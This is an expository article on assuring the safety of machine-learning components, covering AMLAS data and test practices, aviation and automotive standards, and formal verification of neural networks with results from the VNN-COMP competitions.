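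A balanced dataset is not necessarily representative. Extra examples of rare conditions can help a network learn them, but a test set with the same extra examples no longer matches the operational profile. Under AMLAS, verification data should deliberately depart further from that profile by concentrating on difficult conditions and testing the network to breaking point. This is a good way to find failures, but the share of images the network gets wrong then doesn't estimate its failure probability in operation. To estimate that probability, an assessor needs either another test set drawn from the operational profile or a separate error rate for each condition, weighted by how often the condition occurs.

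### How labels affect the measured error

Accuracy, the fourth property, depends largely on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite Krause and colleagues, who compared two sets of labels from the same three retinal specialists. One set came from majority vote and the other from adjudication, in which the specialists resolved their disagreements. Replacing the majority-vote labels with the adjudicated ones reduced the same model's errors by a relative 30%.

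If the model's weights stayed the same, as this description suggests, every patient would have received the same diagnosis either way. The fall would then mean that some of the model's apparent mistakes were labeling errors. Correcting the training labels, by contrast, can also reduce the true error.

Wrong labels also limit how small a failure probability a test can demonstrate. Suppose a network with two possible outputs is wrong on 1 image in 10,000, and 1 test label in 100 is wrong at random. The test will show an error rate of about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. Systematic labelling mistakes can instead hide failures. If the labellers consistently overlook pedestrians half-hidden by parked cars, the network will probably learn to overlook them too, and the test will count this as correct.

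A label audit can estimate how many labels are wrong. The checks Hawkins and colleagues suggest include requiring at least three people to agree on each label and having experts review a random sample. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen labels and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all labels are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require them to check about 30,000 labels and find none wrong, and their own error rate would have to be that low.

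### Keeping test data separate

AMLAS requires three separate data sets. The developers use the first to train and tune networks and the second to compare the candidates. The third is for verification, and the developers never see it.

Using the same test set to choose the best network and to estimate its error rate would bias the estimate. Suppose that 20 candidate networks each mislabel 2% of images, independently of one another, and that the developers compare them on 1,000 test images. Each network will make about 20 mistakes, but by chance the best will typically make about 12. The developers would then report an error rate of 1.2% for a network whose true rate is 2%. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of images removes this bias.

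Hawkins and colleagues give another reason for hiding the verification data from developers. For any one image on which a network fails, developers can train a network that gets it right but is no better at similar images. If they know the verification images, they may fix those particular failures without fixing the underlying weakness. The verification team therefore keeps a log of how it kept the data from developers. For a critical system, the guidance suggests taking the verification data from different hospitals, for example, or giving the job to a separate team or organisation.

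Training and test data can overlap even if nobody looks at the hidden test set. In one AMLAS example, developers enlarge a collection of chest X-rays by rotating each image in steps of 1 degree, up to 15 degrees. If they split the enlarged collection at random, nearly identical copies of the same X-ray would end up in both the training and test data, and the test would partly measure how well the model memorized its training images. They should split the data by patient or hospital before rotating the images.

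### Choosing and training the network

The choice of architecture determines the approximation error, and training affects the estimation error. AMLAS covers both in stage 4, where the developers log their decisions and the reasons for them. They might explain why they chose a neural network over a decision tree, which clinicians can interpret more easily when the data have few dimensions. They might also record that they stopped training once the loss (the quantity minimised in training) had been stable for 10 iterations, or that they penalised extra neurons to get the simplest adequate network. Both measures are meant to prevent overfitting, in which a network fits the noise in its training examples and performs worse on new ones.

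The log supports the claims that the type of model, its settings and the development process were appropriate, but it is weak evidence on its own. It can show that the developers had a reason to stop training early, but not that more training would have made the network worse. To show that, they would need to train a second version for longer and compare the two on the internal test set.

Such comparisons should give more weight to the dangerous mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues reproduce an evaluation of a system that sorts retinal patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation cases. The system classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, while one of the specialists who judged the same cases did so 20 times. The developers could change the threshold for an urgent referral so that the system misses fewer urgent cases but raises more false alarms. Choosing the threshold is a judgement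 about acceptable harm, and a reviewer needs to see in the log how the developers made it.

When a candidate network fails its tests, the developers can look for a pattern in the failures and change the data or the training, since there is no faulty line of code to correct. If a detector does badly in bright sunlight, for instance, they might collect more sunlit images and train it again. They can only find out whether this worked, and whether anything else became worse, by repeating the tests.

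### Checks on the target hardware

The network in the finished vehicle may differ from the one the developers tested. If the onboard computer is too slow for the original network, AMLAS allows the developers to create a less demanding one. They may also convert the original to suit the chip, for example by rounding its weights to fewer digits. The converted network can label some images differently.

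The AMLAS verification pattern contains a goal that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one, but Hawkins and colleagues leave that goal undeveloped. One way to support it is to run the same images through both versions of the network. The converted network can be wrong only where the original is wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{converted}} \;\le\; \text{pfd}_{\text{original}} + P(\text{the two labels differ})$$

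Estimating the last term doesn't require labels, so the developers can use many unlabelled images, provided they come from the operational profile. If the two versions agree on 30,000 independent images, the developers can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on at most about 1 in 10,000.

The developers also have to check the network as part of the complete system. A slow computer or a wait for data from other systems may make it respond too late, so they measure its longest running time in each scenario. Simulators often reproduce sensor noise poorly, including the reflections that confuse laser scanners, so Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the real system, or with real hardware connected to a simulated environment. Another option is shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in its real environment while an established one stays in use.

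The last record is a log of the mistakes that the developers expect, together with a design that tolerates them. In one example, a pedestrian detector has to be 80% accurate, and the car accepts the majority result from several consecutive frames. If 1 frame in 5 were wrong and the errors were independent, the majority result from five frames would be wrong about 6% of the time. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one will often miss the same pedestrian in the next. The real improvement may therefore be much smaller. Correlated errors also limit how much a backup channel improves reliability.

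### From good process to a probability

Test results, label audits and comparisons of converted networks give figures that bear on the failure probability. Most other records describe good practice, which does not by itself give a number. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee that a network will meet its safety requirements. In their patterns, verification shows whether the network meets those requirements, while the arguments about data and learning add confidence in that claim.

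The main defence of process evidence is that good practice removes known causes of failure and so justifies higher prior confidence. To quantify this with Bayes' rule, an assessor would need to know how much more common a practice is among networks that meet a reliability bound than among those that don't. Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% probability that a network's pfd is below 0.0001. If thorough label audits are twice as common among networks that meet this bound, learning of such an audit raises the probability to 67%. Ten independent records of the same strength would raise it above 99.9%.

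Both steps are doubtful in practice. Justifying "twice as common" would require a large collection of comparable networks whose failure probabilities are known. The records are also unlikely to be independent. A team that audits its labels carefully probably keeps its test data separate too, so the tenth record adds much less evidence than the first.

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probability of each depends on the quantities linked to it. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* uses one to model confidence in the valet-parking detector. The network combines doubts about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of testing with conditions such as fog and poor light. This makes the reasoning explicit, but the result can be no better than the probabilities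 put into the network.

Process evidence is more convincing as a check on test results. A measured error rate can be trusted only if the labels are right, the developers have not seen the test images, the images match the operational profile, and the vehicle runs the network that was tested. Lifecycle records let an assessor check these conditions. Only a failed check can be decisive. For example, if the test images turn up in the training set, the measured error rate no longer supports the claim, however careful the developers were otherwise.

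### What standards and regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for its approach to this evidence. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, learning assurance adapts the principles of development assurance to models that learn. Development assurance is the established way of controlling how engineers build aircraft systems. Engineers usually draw their process as a V, with design down one side and testing up the other. EASA draws a W instead, which, according to its *MLEAP final deliverable*, includes data management and independent verification of the data and learning.

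In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says it expects evidence of controls on data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness. It also asks for defined requirements, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use), all linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. The amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how far people rely on the system.

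EASA is still preparing the rules. It issued the second version of its guidance paper in March 2024 and a proposed third version in June 2026. Its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 and covers AI that assists people or works with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

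Industry is writing a more detailed standard through SAE International and EUROCAE, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, limits the first issue to supervised models that do not change in use. It also excludes airborne functions above level C on aviation's development assurance scale, the level that corresponds to "major" failures. Under the draft, the possible effect on safety determines which development objectives apply and what records developers must keep.

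This raises the same puzzle Rushby found in DO-178B, which is how extra objectives can stand in for a measured failure rate. The cap at level C at least keeps networks out of the functions where lacking that rate would matter most. The draft is also not entirely consistent about error. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and an accepted level of error, which suits a failure probability. But it also describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A classifier that meets its target but fails on 1 image in 10,000 fits neither category well.

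The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 with a safety lifecycle for AI components, including guidance on data sets and the assurance argument. Medical devices are getting similar rules for data. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* describes a specification that covers data from planning to decommissioning and requires the data to be accurate, complete and representative.

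### Safety cases for models that change

Some newer safety-case patterns address systems whose lifecycle records can go out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a language model maintained by another company. That company may update the model without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version covered by the safety case. In AMLAS terms, an update could invalidate the records from stage 3 onwards, and the owner may never have had access to the records of the original training data.

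Lee and colleagues propose four reusable patterns. One ties the safety claims to continuing evaluation, so that developers revise the argument when they update and redeploy the model. Another compares the new system with whatever it replaces, for use where there are no agreed correct answers. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. A claim that such a system is no worse than the existing process can be useful, but it doesn't bound the failure probability unless someone knows how often the existing process fails.

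Retraining a frozen classifier raises the same issue because it produces a different network. AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. They may be able to keep the data requirements and label audits, but the old test results are for a network that the vehicle no longer runs. If the failures that prompted the retraining came from the verification set, the developers have learned something about that set and need fresh verification data for the new network.

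## How formal verification proves a property of a network

A test shows what a network does on one input. Formal verification uses mathematics to determine whether a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody would think to test. Zhao and colleagues used it in their only example linking a development activity to a failure probability, so the strength of their pattern depends partly on what verifiers can prove.

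### The question and the possible answers

A verifier needs a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs, and a condition that the output must satisfy throughout the region. For a small network that steers a submarine, the region might be all inputs with an obstacle less than 5 metres ahead and a speed of 1 to 2 metres per second, and the condition might be that the network outputs a lower speed. Users normally also set a time limit.

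The verifier then proves the property, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Most verifiers search for a counterexample. The problem file gives the conditions a counterexample must meet, and the verifier proves the property by showing that no input meets them. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always proves the property or finds a counterexample if it has enough time.

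Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof is harder to check because it may consist of thousands of separate cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) name checkable proofs as a long-term goal in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run research teams' verifiers on shared problems.

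### Local robustness and wider properties

For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define it for changes of at most $\epsilon$ to each input value. If $s_j(x')$ is the classifier's score for label $j$ on image $x'$, and $c$ is the correct label of the original image $x$, then $c$ must keep the highest score:

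$$s_c(x') - s_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every label } j \neq c \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

The verifier therefore has to show that the smallest of these differences stays above zero. With $\epsilon$ = 1/255, each colour value may move up or down by one level out of 256. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph has 3,072 colour values, so even with changes this small, the number of images in the region has more than 1,400 digits.

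Other properties cover a whole operating range. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft, has 300 hidden units, and outputs a score for each of five possible advisories. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

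The cersyve problems in the competition cover every state a controlled system can be in, within fixed limits. The network includes both the control policy and a model of the system's motion. The verifier has to prove that the states the network marks as safe satisfy the safety constraints, and that the system never leaves those states. Such a proof applies to the real system only if the model of its motion is accurate.

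Image classifiers rarely have properties this broad, because no formula states which images show a pipe. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from one image whose label is known. Another solution is to put a second network in front of the classifier. In one set of competition problems, that network takes an image of a handwritten digit and a few numbers describing how far to slant it, and generates the slanted image. The verifier can then check the classifier over a range of slants, which is closer to what happens in use than independent changes to each pixel. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate.

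In 2026 the competition introduced a file format that can describe properties of several networks at once. Developers could use it to ask whether a network converted for an onboard computer always agrees with the original within a region of inputs. A proof of agreement would replace some of the sampling needed to estimate how often the two versions differ.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

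Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but doesn't prove the requirement, because 2 is greater than 1.5.

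The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although both depend on $x$. For $y$ to reach 2, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would both have to be 1, which would require $x$ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Splitting the region at $x = 0$ gives a tighter bound. Between 0 and 1, $-x$ is never positive, so $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. Between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input in the region, so the requirement is proved.

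Now suppose $y$ must always be at least 0.1. Splitting cannot prove this, because the input $x$ = 0.05 is a counterexample that gives $y$ = 0.05.

Random testing would have found that failure quickly, since a tenth of the inputs violate the requirement. If the requirement were $y \ge 0.0001$, only 1 input in 10,000 would violate it, and a thousand random tests would probably all pass. A verifier still could not prove this requirement, however long it ran. Most verifiers also search for counterexamples by following the slope of the output towards a violation, which here leads directly to $x = 0$.

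### Exact solving

Each ReLU has two modes. If its input is positive, it is active and passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the mode of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming, a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints, can check whether the property holds. A verifier could therefore get an exact answer by trying every combination of modes. The two-unit network has only four combinations, but for an ACAS Xu network with 300 units the number has 91 digits.

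Reluplex, a solver from 2017, made this approach practical for networks of that size. It extends the simplex algorithm, a common method for solving linear programs. Reluplex first allows the inputs and outputs of some units to violate the ReLU rule, then repairs these violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case only when a unit keeps needing repair, and many units never need splitting.

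The first runs on the ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the July 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Part of the improvement comes from newer hardware and part from a change in methods, as leading verifiers now mostly calculate bounds and use exact solvers only for small networks.

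### Why no method is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One way to show that it is at least as hard as other NP-complete problems is to encode 3-SAT as a network. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The competition includes 100 such problems encoded as networks with one hidden layer.

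With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 when the example clause is false, which happens only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The network has one such unit for each clause, and its first output is 1 minus their sum. This output equals 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which have no meaning in the puzzle. To exclude these, the second output sums $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the inputs. Each term is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property to verify is that no input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is zero. Any counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof means that the puzzle has no solution.

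A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and finding one would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Verification is one of these problems, because a proposed counterexample is quick to check.

This is a worst-case result and gives little information about any particular network. Four verifiers solved all 100 puzzles in 2026, although some of the puzzles had as many as 100 variables.

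The difficulty of a problem depends heavily on its unstable units, the ones that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. A unit that stays in one mode throughout the region is linear there, so the verifier never has to split it. Larger regions usually have more unstable units. The required margin also matters. If the property for the two-unit network had been only $y \le 2$, interval arithmetic would have proved it without splitting.

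Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Suppose the input $z$ of a unit always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always active and outputs $z$. The expression $\text{ReLU}(z-2) - \text{ReLU}(2-z) + 2$ also equals $z$, but it contains two unstable units. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, adds unstable units without changing the network's function to create harder problems for the competition. The number of unstable units therefore depends on the weights training happened to produce as well as on the task.

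### Bounds from straight lines

Interval arithmetic failed on the small network because it lost track of how both units depend on $x$. Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the input $z$ of the unit lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

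The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can choose its slope $\alpha$.

In the small network, $l$ is −1 and $u$ is 1 for both units. The upper lines are $(x + 1)/2$ for $h_1$ and $(1 - x)/2$ for $h_2$. When the verifier adds them, $x$ cancels out, which gives $y \le 1$. This proves the requirement $y \le 1.5$ without a split.

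In a deep network, a verifier can apply the same idea backwards from the output. It replaces the units in the last hidden layer with their lines, then those in the layer before, until it has a linear function of the inputs alone. To find a lower bound, it uses the lower line for a unit whose output has a positive coefficient and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. It can then easily find the function's smallest value over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

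This is called bound propagation. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition in 2025 and 2026, runs it on graphics processors, which handle many calculations at once, and adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to make the final bound as tight as possible. Other verifiers, such as PyRAT and CORA, enclose the possible values of a layer in zonotopes, which are symmetrical many-sided shapes that also record how the values depend on one another.

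The bounds are sound but can be too loose to show whether the property holds. At $x = 0$, the lines in the small network allow $y$ to be anything from 0 to 1, although its true value is 0. In a deep network, each layer loosens the bounds further.

### Branch-and-bound

When the bounds are too loose, most leading verifiers split the problem and calculate new bounds for each part. They discard the parts they have proved, split the rest again, and stop if they find a counterexample. This method is called branch-and-bound. Splitting the small network at $x = 0$ was a simple case of it.

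A verifier can split either the input region or the modes of an unstable unit. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 parts, but doing the same for all 3,072 values of a small photograph produces a 925-digit number of parts, so verifiers usually split units for images. If a verifier keeps splitting until every ReLU has a fixed mode, the network is linear on each part and the verifier can check that part exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks. However, each round of splits can double the number of parts, so 20 rounds could produce about a million.

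Much recent progress has come from avoiding parts that don't need checking. NeuralSAT borrows a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. It records each combination of modes it finds to be impossible and skips every other part that contains that combination. α,β-CROWN adds inequalities that rule out combinations the straight lines would allow. In 2025 its developers introduced a method that removes the already proved portion of a region. They report that it cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on one group of control problems.

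A deliberately basic verifier called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much these techniques help. It searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. In the main track of the 2026 competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but SuperSimple completed only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of this gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. Even so, judging by these figures, finding failures is often easy and most of the effort goes into proving that there are none.

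### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the training images themselves. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for a small change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible, and the network trains on the changed image. This makes successful attacks harder to find but does not guarantee that none exist, because the search may have missed the worst change.

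Certified training uses bounds in place of that search. For each image, it calculates an upper limit on the loss over all allowed changes and adjusts the weights to reduce this limit. The best current methods mostly calculate the limit with interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic failed on the small network, and Kaulen and colleagues call its success in training surprising. One likely reason is that training can select weights for which the intervals are tight, so a loose bound is less of a drawback during training than it is for a finished network.

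Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss from an attack and the upper limit on the loss calculated from the intervals. SABR calculates intervals for a smaller box inside the allowed region, centred on a change that an attack has found.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained with MTL-IBP, four of which appear below. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet contains larger photographs of 200 kinds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

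| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Conventional networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The standard-width network trained for changes of 2/255 mislabels about one in six unaltered images. Training for changes of 8/255 raises this to more than two in five. Such an error rate would rule out most safety-related uses, whatever the verifier could prove about the images the network labels correctly.

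The certified accuracy in the table also depends partly on the verifier. The wide network scores 60.3% and the standard one 66.0%, but the wide network may still be the more robust of the two. If every unanswered case turned out to be robust, their scores would rise to 74.6% and 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, which adds up to about 35 days of computing for those checks alone.

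Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up by changing the training method's settings. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers have compared these methods badly, because each paper usually reports one setting and many of the settings were poorly tuned. They instead searched automatically for the settings at which neither ordinary nor certified accuracy could improve without reducing the other. Their search often found settings that beat the published results, and recent progress turned out to be smaller than earlier papers had suggested. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees, so the choice of method depends on how much ordinary accuracy the application needs.

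### Statistical certificates

For networks too large for these methods, developers can settle for a guarantee that holds with high probability. The best-known technique is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and outputs the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, and its answers can differ from the original network's.

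Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning label has a probability $p$ of more than one half. The vote then cannot change for any image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of the original, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the distance is 0.58.

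This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it depends on the size of the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 1/255 moves it by 0.22, well within the limit. The same change to all 196,608 values of an image from the underwater vehicle moves it by 1.74, three times the limit.

The link between $p$ and $R$ is mathematically certain, but nobody can calculate $p$ for a large network. The user instead estimates a lower limit for $p$ from the noisy copies, perhaps with 99.9% confidence. Than and Phan's objection to guarantees for modified networks applies here too, unless the vehicle uses the vote in operation, which would require running the network many times for every image. But the method needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size that is fast enough to run repeatedly.

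Some verifiers use another statistical method, conformal prediction, to calculate a range that contains the output for, say, 99.9% of inputs drawn at random from the region. Even when this claim is correct, it is weaker than a proof. In the small network, $y$ is at least 0.0001 for 99.9% of inputs, but the requirement that $y$ is always at least 0.0001 does not hold. A safety case that includes such a result has to state how the inputs were drawn, since random points in the region may not resemble the inputs the network receives in use.

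The word "proved" in a verifier's output can also hide this difference. SobolBox, which entered the competition in both years, reports some properties as proved after sampling the network and searching for extreme outputs. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound.

### What verifiers can handle now

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track (95%), each with either a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, and the organisers scaled the results so that the best verifier on each of the 16 problem sets got 100. α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

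In 2026 the main track grew to 24 sets and 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%) and scored 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, followed by PyRAT with 1,813.6. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The overall percentages depend heavily on which problems the organisers include. In 2025, 1,080 of the 2,699 problems came from one set, safeNLP, which uses tiny networks to classify sentences. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven sets.

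| Problems | Weights in each network | Inputs | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collisions) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
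| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

Small changes between the years mean little because the problems in some sets changed. For example, one of the VGG16 properties was false in 2025, but none were false in 2026. "Unsolved" also means only that the verifier could not settle the problem within the time limit, which was 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 and transformer problems.

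Verification is already practical for the aircraft-parts problems that Collins Aerospace proposed. The networks use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long a component will last. Some properties are wide "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to stay within a given range whenever certain readings stay within theirs. Others are local checks, in which between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Seven verifiers solved all 62 problems in 2026.

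The number of weights in an image classifier is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, nearly two thousand times as many as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem in both years and fewer than two-thirds of the transformer problems. This is partly because some of the VGG16 problems change only one pixel, though others change every pixel. One pixel affects only a three-by-three patch of positions in the first layer of VGG16, so nearly all the units there keep a constant value and cannot be unstable.

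The transformer problems allow every colour value to change by 1/255. A transformer multiplies together quantities that each depend on the image, and it uses curved functions, whereas a ReLU is made of straight pieces. The verifier needs looser or more complicated bounds for these operations. To make the set harder, the proposers removed images for which basic bound propagation already gave a proof. They also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so nearly all the remaining properties may be true. In 2026 the verifier ACT reported all 200 as proved, although it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems. Because the set has so few known counterexamples, a wrong answer would be hard to detect.

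These transformers are also far smaller than those used in practice. They have two or three layers and label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The large vision transformer for which Than and Phan calculated an error bound has about 300 million weights, roughly four thousand times as many.

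## What a verification result says about reliability

A verifier's proof covers one region of inputs, while the failure probability (pfd) depends on every input the network will meet. Zhao and colleagues connect the two with a picture. They draw the input space as a line, mark several inputs on it, and shade the stretch around each one where a verifier has proved that the network's label stays the same. For simplicity they assume a uniform operational profile, so every part of the line is equally likely to supply the next input. If the shading leaves out a fraction $\epsilon$ of the line, the next input lands outside it with probability $\epsilon$, and they conclude that the pfd is at most $\epsilon$. (Their text calls this a lower bound, but the inequality they give is an upper one. Here $\epsilon$ is a probability, whereas for local robustness it was the size of a change.)

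### From proved regions to a bound

The same argument works for any profile if $\epsilon$ is the probability that the next input falls outside all the proved regions:

$$\text{pfd} \;=\; \underbrace{P(\text{wrong label, inside a proved region})}_{\text{assumed to be } 0} \;+\; \underbrace{P(\text{wrong label, outside})}_{\text{at most } \epsilon} \;\le\; \epsilon$$

Suppose the proved regions cover 97% of the profile. Even if the network mislabels every input in the remaining 3%, its pfd is 0.03.

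The first term is zero only if the network is right throughout the proved regions, which local robustness alone doesn't guarantee. Zhao and colleagues define robustness as equal predictions for nearby inputs, whether or not the predictions are correct. A network that labels every image "pipe" satisfies this definition everywhere, so $\epsilon$ would be zero, but the network would be wrong on every image without a pipe. Read literally, the definition also applies to every possible input. On a continuous range of inputs, only a network that gives every input the same label could satisfy it, because any other network gives different labels to some inputs that are close together.

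The argument therefore needs someone to check that the network labels the centre of each region correctly. It also assumes, as Zhao and colleagues do, that every input in a region has the same true label as the centre. Suppose a pedestrian in fog differs from the road behind by only 8 brightness levels out of 255. If the developers verify changes of up to 8 levels around an image of the empty road, the region includes the image with the pedestrian, so a proof that the network labels the whole region "empty road" also proves that it misses this pedestrian.

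The assessor must also know the profile well enough to calculate $\epsilon$, and the verifier must be sound. Small violations of these conditions need not ruin the bound if someone can measure them. If 1% of operational inputs fall inside proved regions but get the wrong label, the bound in the example rises from 0.03 to 0.04. For doubts that nobody can measure, Zhao and colleagues attach a confidence $\theta$ to the bound:

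$$P(\text{pfd} \le \epsilon) = \theta$$

They describe finding $\theta$ rigorously as an open challenge, which may require expert judgement and statistics on how reliable verification tools are.

### The calculation for images

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each of its 60,000 training images has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Suppose a verifier proved local robustness around every one of these images for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Each region is a box at most 0.6 wide in 784 directions, so together the regions fill at most

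$$60{,}000 \times 0.6^{784} \;\approx\; 10^{-169}$$

of the space of possible images. The true share is even smaller, because regions can overlap and because a black pixel can only get brighter, which halves its range. With a uniform profile, $\epsilon$ would be 1 for all practical purposes, so the bound is vacuous.

The cause is the number of inputs. With one input, two regions of this width would cover every possible value, and with five inputs, 32 would be enough. With 784 inputs, covering every possible image takes at least $2^{784}$ regions, or about $10^{236}$, because no region can contain two different images made up entirely of black and white pixels. Wider regions don't help. For 60,000 of them to have enough total volume to cover every image, each would have to allow changes of about 0.49 per pixel, which can fade any black-and-white digit to an almost uniform grey.

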